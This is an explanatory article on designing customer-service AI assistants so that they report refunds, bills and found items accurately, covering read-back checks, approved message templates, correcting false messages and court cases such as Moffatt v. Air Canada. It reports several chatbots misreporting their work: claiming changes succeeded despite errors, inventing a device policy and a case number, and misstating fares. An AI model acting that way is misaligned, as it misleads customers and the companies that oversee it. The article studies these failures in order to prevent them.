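Customers should hear where an item is only when they need to collect it. JR East's *ＪＲ東日本 Chat Botで「お忘れ物チャット」を開始します* (2019) describes a chat service for lost wallets that the company started that year. An operator searched the system and, if a wallet was close to the description, the service told the customer which station had it. This is convenient if the wallet is hers, but otherwise she makes a wasted journey, and a dishonest claimant learns where to try to claim it.

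A search that finds nothing can also go out of date, because somebody may hand the item in the next day. Staff at Toei, which runs buses and subways for the Tokyo government, search again the next day, but only once, according to Toei Transportation's *Lost and Found / Inquiries*. If the assistant promises to keep looking, the company needs to have scheduled another search.

### Umbrellas, phones, keys and documents

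To identify a common object, staff need details that come from use. For umbrellas, JStories mentions the handle and signs of wear as well as the color and pattern, and a repair or a name on the strap would also help. Southeastern's staff found 2,056 backpacks in a year, or about 40 a week, so even the right brand and color may fit several bags in storage. Staff should look at all the close candidates before they question the claimant, and choose a detail that differs between the items.

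A phone has a better identifier, its serial number. ianVisits' *Another increase in lost property left on London transport* (2016) advised owners to note this number because the lost-property office would ask for it to tell identical phones apart. The IMEI, which identifies a phone to mobile networks, can also be used for this. Staff can compare either number with the device, or with the network's record if the phone won't switch on. At the counter, they can also ask the claimant to unlock the phone. The assistant should never ask for the passcode in the chat, because sharing it there could expose everything on the phone.

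Keys have almost nothing on them to show who owns them. If the owner has a spare, staff can compare it with the found key, which is a much better test than a description of the key ring. Staff shouldn't link the keys to a name or address in any message, because the wrong person could then use the keys.

Documents make it easy to find the owner, but contacting the wrong person is risky. If an assistant sends that person a picture of a passport to ask "Is this yours?", it gives a stranger the owner's name, date of birth and passport number. Staff should compare the document with the name and birth date in the customer's report. If the customer's only identity card is in her lost wallet, she should describe the wallet's contents before staff open it. They can then compare the photo on the card with her face.

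Some lost cards and documents never go back to their owners. TfL securely destroys loose bank cards and takes no enquiries about them. Charlotte's airport may shred items with personal details or mail them back to a passport agency, according to CLT Airport's *Left It Behind*. The assistant has to know these rules, or it will leave a customer waiting for a destroyed card when she should be ordering another.

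### When two people claim the same item

Two honest people can have lost the same model of backpack, and the program may propose the same bag to both. The store should hold the bag as soon as a second claim arrives, even if the first person already has an appointment to collect it. Staff then question each claimant separately about the same withheld details, without revealing the other's answers or identity.

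Arriving first isn't evidence of ownership. A matching serial number is stronger evidence than a good description, and a dated photo showing the same scratch is stronger than a receipt for the model, since thousands of people may have a receipt for the same model. Staff should also search the store again for a second bag. In the earlier figures, 30 of the 205 people with a wrong proposal had an item in the store that the program had missed.

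If both claims remain plausible, the store should keep the bag and pass the case to whoever has the authority to settle it, such as a manager, the police or a court. An assistant shouldn't settle it by choosing the claim with the higher score, because the score measures only how well a description fits the bag.

### Items that move or disappear after the match

A correct match can be useless by the time the customer arrives, because the item may have been moved. Before October 2025, JR Central, another Japanese railway company, kept items at stations for a few days to about two weeks, then sent them to the police. According to JR Central's *「落とし物クラウドfind」の導入等によるお忘れ物案内サービスの利便性向上について* (2025), it now keeps most of them for three months at its own center. Some still go to the police by law, including those worth 100,000 yen or more.

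When a train runs over two companies' lines, either company may end up with a lost bag. Since August 2026, Keio and Toei have offered a joint search for their through trains, announced in Toei Transportation's *８月 19 日より、京王電鉄の「find chat」横断検索ネットワーク参画で「京王線×都営新宿線」直通列車のお忘れ物捜索がシームレスに！* (2026). This search may find a bag that the customer's own operator has never held. The checker must then use the custody log of the company holding the bag, and a "ready to collect" message must name that company's counter.

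Disposal dates need the same care. Under TfL's privacy notice, unclaimed items become TfL's property three months after someone hands them in, but on its customer page the three months run from the date of loss. If a passenger loses an umbrella on June 1 and someone hands it in on June 10, the deadline is September 10 under the privacy notice and September 1 under the customer page. If she reports the loss on August 20 and TfL takes the full 15 days it allows for an enquiry, she gets her answer on September 4, when the umbrella may already have gone to charity.

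A store can avoid disposing of an item before a match is confirmed by putting a hold on it, with an end date, as soon as it becomes a serious candidate. The people who send items to charity or auction have to know about the hold, and staff need to confirm that it appears in the log. For electronics, the hold must also prevent erasure. TSA removes and destroys the memory of unclaimed devices, or destroys the whole device, after 30 days.

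The software should check the log just before it sends "ready to collect", and again on the morning of the appointment. If the item has moved, the customer needs the new location before she sets out. If the store has disposed of it, staff should find out when, under which rule and whether she had already reported it lost. A charity or auction house may still have the item, so the store should ask before closing the case.

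### After release to the wrong person

Suppose the store gives the backpack to a man on Monday, and on Wednesday a woman describes the library card and shows a photo of herself wearing the bag. The assistant should tell her only that the store is investigating and that a named person will contact her. If it relied on the log, which lists the return as completed, it would tell her that the owner has already collected the bag.

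A member of staff should first compare both claims with the evidence in the log, because the second claimant may be the dishonest one. If the store did make a mistake, speed matters more than working out who was to blame:

- Contact the recipient, ask him to keep the item unused and arrange to collect it at the store's expense. Don't give him the owner's name or address.
- Tell the owner what the wrong person may have, so that she can lock her phone, cancel her cards or change her locks.
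- Add an entry to the log saying that the release was a mistake, but leave the original entry in place as evidence.
- Reopen the recipient's own report and search for his item, which may still be in the store.
- Bring in the police if he refuses to return the item or appears to have lied to get it.

If the item doesn't come back, the store should offer compensation without making the owner wait for a police investigation to end. The amount should cover everything the mistake cost her, including new locks if the item was a set of keys. Her legal rights depend on the country, the store's terms and any law that governs the operator. In common-law countries, a store that hands a person's property to someone else can be liable for its value even if it acted in good faith. If a phone or document has exposed personal data, the operator may also have to notify the data protection regulator within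 a fixed time.

Staff should then look for other items released on the same weak evidence. If the man passed the check because the library card was visible in a published photograph, staff need to choose a new detail to withhold for every item with an uncropped photograph before releasing that item.

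## Telling the customer, and correcting a wrong message

A check on a refund, a bill or a found bag returns true, false or unknown, and that result then has to be put into words for the customer. If the assistant chooses the words freely, it may misstate the result and make the check useless. In tests by Sadon and colleagues, some assistants reported a change as made even after receiving a clear error message.

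### Filling the message from the record

It is safer to let the model choose the tone but not the facts. For the $84 refund on the boots, the steps would be:

1. The read-back returns its result and the fields behind it: 8400 cents, US dollars, "succeeded", September 15 and the refund's reference.
2. Ordinary code picks the approved sentence for that result and status, and fills in the amount, date and reference.
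3. The model writes the text around it, such as a greeting or an answer to a question about boot sizes, and leaves a marked gap for the approved sentence.
4. Code searches the model's text for amounts, dates, references and words such as "refunded" or "credited". If it finds any, it discards the model's text and keeps only the approved sentence.
5. The software sends the message and saves a copy.

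The assistant must have no other way of sending an outcome message. Otherwise it can answer before the read-back has finished.

Code can also get the facts wrong when it converts them. Dividing by 100 turns 8,400 cents into $84, but would also turn 8,400 yen into 84, because yen have no cents. If the processor records times in UTC, a refund issued in New York at 8:30 p.m. on September 14 will be dated September 15. Each language needs its own approved sentences, since a model that translates "we've sent $84 to your card issuer" could easily produce "you've received $84".

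A message can have the right figures and still mislead by leaving something out. If a customer asked for a refund of both the boots and the $6 postage, the message should cover each: "We've sent $84 for the boots to your card issuer. We haven't refunded the $6 postage."

If a customer asks "So it's all done?" and the assistant answers "Yes!", that answer is an outcome message, but it contains no words that a search for such messages would catch. Whenever a customer asks about an open transaction, the software should therefore read the record again and reply with the approved sentence for what it finds.

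When the result is unknown, the system should be able to send only a "not yet confirmed" message, such as "We're still checking your $84 refund and can't confirm it yet. We'll write to you by 5 p.m. today." The system should promise a time only after it has put the case in someone's queue with that deadline.

### What waiting and stiff wording cost

Waiting for the read-back delays every customer slightly, but it spares a few of them the much longer delay caused by a false message. Suppose the check adds five seconds to each chat, and a customer who gets a false message loses 20 minutes when she finds out and gets in touch again. The check saves customers time overall if it prevents a false message in more than one of every 240 chats (5 seconds ÷ 1,200 seconds), or about 0.4%. If the wait were a full minute, the threshold would be one in 20, or 5%.

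These figures are illustrative and leave out worse losses, such as an overdraft, but they still support a short wait for everyone, followed by a "not yet confirmed" message for the few cases that take longer. Some of those customers will write again. If a quarter do, and 40 out of 1,000 refunds a day are still unconfirmed, the company has ten more contacts a day to handle. Giving customers a definite time for the next message, and keeping to it, should reduce that number.

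Approved sentences can sound stiff, and some are hard to understand. "Refund status: pending" is accurate, but the customer may not know whether she has to do anything. The company can test its wording by asking people what they think has happened to their money. Asking whether they liked the message would be a poor test, because the raters in Bodhwani and colleagues' study were often satisfied with conversations that had failed. Too much caution also does harm, because customers can't tell confirmed refunds from unconfirmed ones if both come with a warning that nothing is guaranteed.

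### Voice calls

On a call, the customer hears nothing while the software queries the processor, and after a few seconds she may think the line has dropped. If the designer lets the model keep talking to fill the silence, the model may well state the expected result before the processor responds. Many voice systems also start speaking a sentence before the model has finished generating it, so code can't check the whole sentence first.

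The software should therefore keep outcome sentences away from the model and read out only approved text. It can fill the wait with statements that are true whatever the result turns out to be:

| Time since the request | What the caller hears |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | "I'm going to check the refund record. This can take up to 30 seconds." |
| 10 seconds | "I'm still checking. While we wait, what's the best number for a text message?" |
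| 30 seconds | "I can't confirm the refund yet. We'll text you by 5 p.m., whatever the result." |

"I've just put that through for you" sounds like harmless filler, but the caller will take it as confirmation.

Callers can mishear $15 as $50, or interrupt before the assistant finishes. If the assistant says "We've sent $84 to your card issuer, and it can take ten business days", a caller who cuts in halfway won't hear about the ten days. A text message with the amount, status, date and reference solves both problems. The company should also save the audio the caller heard and mark any interruption, because the model may have generated more text than the system played.

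### A refund that nobody announced

A company that worries only about false claims of success may tell the customer nothing. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to tell customer about refund decision* (2025) describes such a case in New Zealand, though it didn't involve a chatbot. A customer called Todd reported that his granddaughter had spent $200 on his credit card without permission. The bank refunded the money on December 16, 2024, but didn't tell him.

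When Todd asked at a branch in March 2025, staff could see that the bank had closed the case but couldn't see the result. The fraud team later confirmed the refund to the branch, but nobody told Todd. On April 24, branch staff wrongly sent him to the credit card company. He swore at them, and the bank's security team sent him a warning letter. He learned of the refund only when he phoned about the letter. In May, staff served him with a trespass notice.

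The ombudsman found that the bank should have told Todd clearly and promptly, and that banks should generally communicate such decisions within 20 working days. He accepted $1,000 for the stress and inconvenience, five times the refund.

Reading back the record would have confirmed this refund, so the missing check was on the message. Every night, the software can look for messages with no matching refund and refunds with no message. It should also keep a case open until a message that matches the final record has been delivered. Branch staff and assistants need to see the result itself, because they can't tell from "closed" whether the customer got her money.

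### How to correct a wrong message

Suppose that the assistant told the customer on Tuesday, September 15, that the shop had refunded $84, and the nightly comparison finds no refund. The correction should go in this order:

1. **Find the true state.** Read the refund record again, including any request that is still in progress.
2. **Stop whatever rests on the false statement.** For a refund, this might be an automatic reminder that the money is on its way. For a bill, it might be a late fee or a payment about to go out, and for a found item, a disposal date or another person's appointment.
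3. **Put the transaction right, if the customer is owed it.** The new refund goes through approval and read-back like any other.
4. **Tell her plainly.** The correction should state what the earlier message got wrong, what is true now and what happens next.
5. **Decide whether to honor the statement**, if it promised more than the company owed.
6. **Search for other people who received the same false statement.**
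7. **Keep the evidence together**, including the wrong message.

If the new refund goes through on September 16, the message could be: "On Tuesday we told you that we had refunded $84 for your boots. That was wrong. We sent the refund today, and it usually appears by September 30. If our mistake cost you anything, such as an overdraft fee, please reply and we'll look into it." If the refund is still unconfirmed, the company should admit the mistake immediately and tell her about the new refund later. She may have dropped a dispute with her card issuer because of the first message, and the deadline for that dispute still applies.

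The correction should go out by email or text as well as in the chat, which she may never open again.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had to correct a false statement about its subscription policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Cursor's support bot told a developer in April 2025 that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy", told users they were free to use several machines, and blamed an incorrect response from an AI support bot.

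That correction is admirably clear. But the invented rule had already spread on Reddit and Hacker News, so writing only to the developer who asked would have missed many of the people who believed it. A read-back can't catch an invented rule, so Cursor would have had to compare the bot's answer with its actual policies or let the bot quote only approved policy text.

### What to leave in the assistant's history

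When the customer returns, the assistant, or another one that takes over the case, will read the old conversation. The company may want to delete or rewrite the false statement before then. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such edits in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped AI agents partway through tasks, changed either the history or the database state, and had a model continue from there.

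In AppWorld, the test with simulated personal apps, they stopped each agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the recorded reply reported success or failure. The next model completed the whole task this often:

| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| History shows success | 49% | 28% |
| History shows failure | 38% | 45% |

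False reports of success did the most damage, but false reports of failure were harmful too. In tasks that involved adding a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. In a refund system, the duplicate entry would be a second payment.

In the other test, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, after each had already entered a wrong value. When the researchers added a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the next model got 66% of the following entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the figure fell to 44%, from 50% with the history unchanged. A note that pointed out the error without giving the right value had no clear effect.

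These weren't customer service tasks, and the truthful note differed from the rewritten history in several ways, including who appeared to have written it. The note also helped mostly with the one entry it named. Even so, Pakhomov and colleagues give good reason to keep the false statement and add a correction next to it. For the boots, software could add: "The message of September 15 was wrong. At 9:10 a.m. on September 16, the processor's record showed no refund, and the shop still owed $84." After the new refund, it should add another note with the current state, or the next assistant may pay again.

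### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the boots example, the shop owed the $84 anyway, so it had nothing to decide. Cases are harder when the assistant promised something the customer wasn't due, as in the bereavement-fare dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. The chatbot told him that if he had "already travelled", he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week.

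Air Canada refused to pay the customer, even after an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee told him that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

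Air Canada also pointed to the correct page on its website. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the website against another. The airline's defense based on its terms failed because it didn't supply them.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute had he known he would have to pay full fare.

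The award was 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, but the calculation contains two errors. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which total $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. The reduced outbound fare with taxes and charges comes to $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. By the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, or $20 more.

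The Moffatt decision is a small-claims ruling that depended on carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss, and Mondaq points out that it doesn't bind US courts. PYMNTS goes too far in describing it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems state. The case also concerned a misstated policy rather than a false report of a refund. If an assistant reports a refund that was never issued, a customer who is owed the money can claim the refund itself. Moffatt's argument matters more to a customer who wasn't owed anything but acted on what the assistant told her.

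### Later rulings, and when to honor a promise

A German court has since gone further on responsibility, though in a different area of law. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a cosmetic clinic's chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct.

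The court papers published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, show that the clinic had already admitted the false statements, called them a regrettable technical slip and changed the chatbot. But it refused to sign a formal undertaking not to repeat them. As of June 2026, the judgment wasn't final and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Munich court LG München I (2026) similarly attributed a search engine's AI summaries to the search company. Neither German case involved a refund or a bill.

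Companies often have to decide whether to honor a chatbot's message long before a court rules on it. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a customer's car, then honored it after the broadcaster CBC asked about it. The dealer now lets only people make offers. Robert Brown, the home-warranty customer in Utah, also got his $3,000 only after a reporter called, and it is hard to defend a rule that pays customers because they found a journalist.

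A fairer rule is to base the remedy on what the customer did because of the message. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells two customers that return postage is free. One has already paid $18 to post her parcel, so the company should reimburse her. The other hasn't sent anything yet, so the company can correct the message before she loses money. If the promise was small, honoring it for both may cost less than arguing.

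If the customer tricked the assistant into making the promise, or the offer was obviously a mistake, the company has a better case for refusing to honour it. A person should make that decision, give reasons and treat customers in the same position alike.

### Finding the others

According to Mondaq, a wrong answer may trigger several duties, including finding out whether other users were affected. For transactions, this mostly means comparing lists. If the fault that produced the false $84 message lasted two days, the shop can check every refund message from those days for a matching refund. Out of 600 messages, it might find 45 without one, though only four of those customers have complained. If the shop corrected only those four cases, the other 41 customers would still be waiting for money it never sent.

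Each of the 45 still needs its own check before the shop pays. The search should cover some time before and after the known fault, because a fault usually starts before the first complaint.

False statements about policy are harder to find because no list of transactions shows them. The company can search its chats for the subject, such as return postage, and have a person read the results. If one wrong instruction caused all the errors, searching for chats that used that version of the instructions may be quicker than searching by words.

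### The case file

The company needs to keep five things together under one case number:

| Item | What to keep | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's own words and the time | What she asked for, and when a legal deadline may have started |
| Approval | The exact transaction, the evidence, the reviewer and the time | Who allowed what |
| Tool reply | The full reply or timeout, and the idempotency key | Whether a repeat was safe |
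| Read-back | The fields returned and the time of the query | What the record showed when the message went out |
| Message | The text or audio as delivered, with any later correction | What the customer was told |

Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. A correction gets a new entry with its own timestamp, so that a reader can see what the company knew and when.

Moffatt won partly because he had kept better records than the airline. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, no copy of the terms it relied on and no evidence of a different bereavement fare. Rivers inferred that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and used Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. In Todd's case, branch staff made no record on the day they served the trespass notice, so neither the bank nor the Banking Ombudsman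 Scheme had an account from the time explaining why they had served it.

The file will contain personal data, so the company should limit who can open it and delete it once no claim or legal duty requires the company to keep it.

### Reaching a person in California

A new California law will give some customers who doubt a message a way to ask a person about it, starting January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States and protects customers whose account address is in California.

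During regular business hours, such a business must let customers ask for a human agent on every platform where it offers customer service, through ordinary commands or menu choices. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will contact her

Once a customer has reached a person, the business must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The business also can't present a chatbot as a human, and must tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

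The 15-minute requirement doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and a business doesn't have to open a new channel. A business that has reasonable, practicable standards designed to achieve compliance counts as making a good-faith effort. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and telecom and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies or circumstances outside the business's control. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

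An assistant can also falsely tell a customer that it has passed their case to a person, as Facebook's bot did when it invented a case number. Before the assistant says "someone will call you at 2 p.m. tomorrow", the software should check that the appointment is in the calendar. The person who calls also needs the case file. The law doesn't require that person to have access to the refund record, and Todd spoke to staff at his branch twice without learning that the bank had already paid him.
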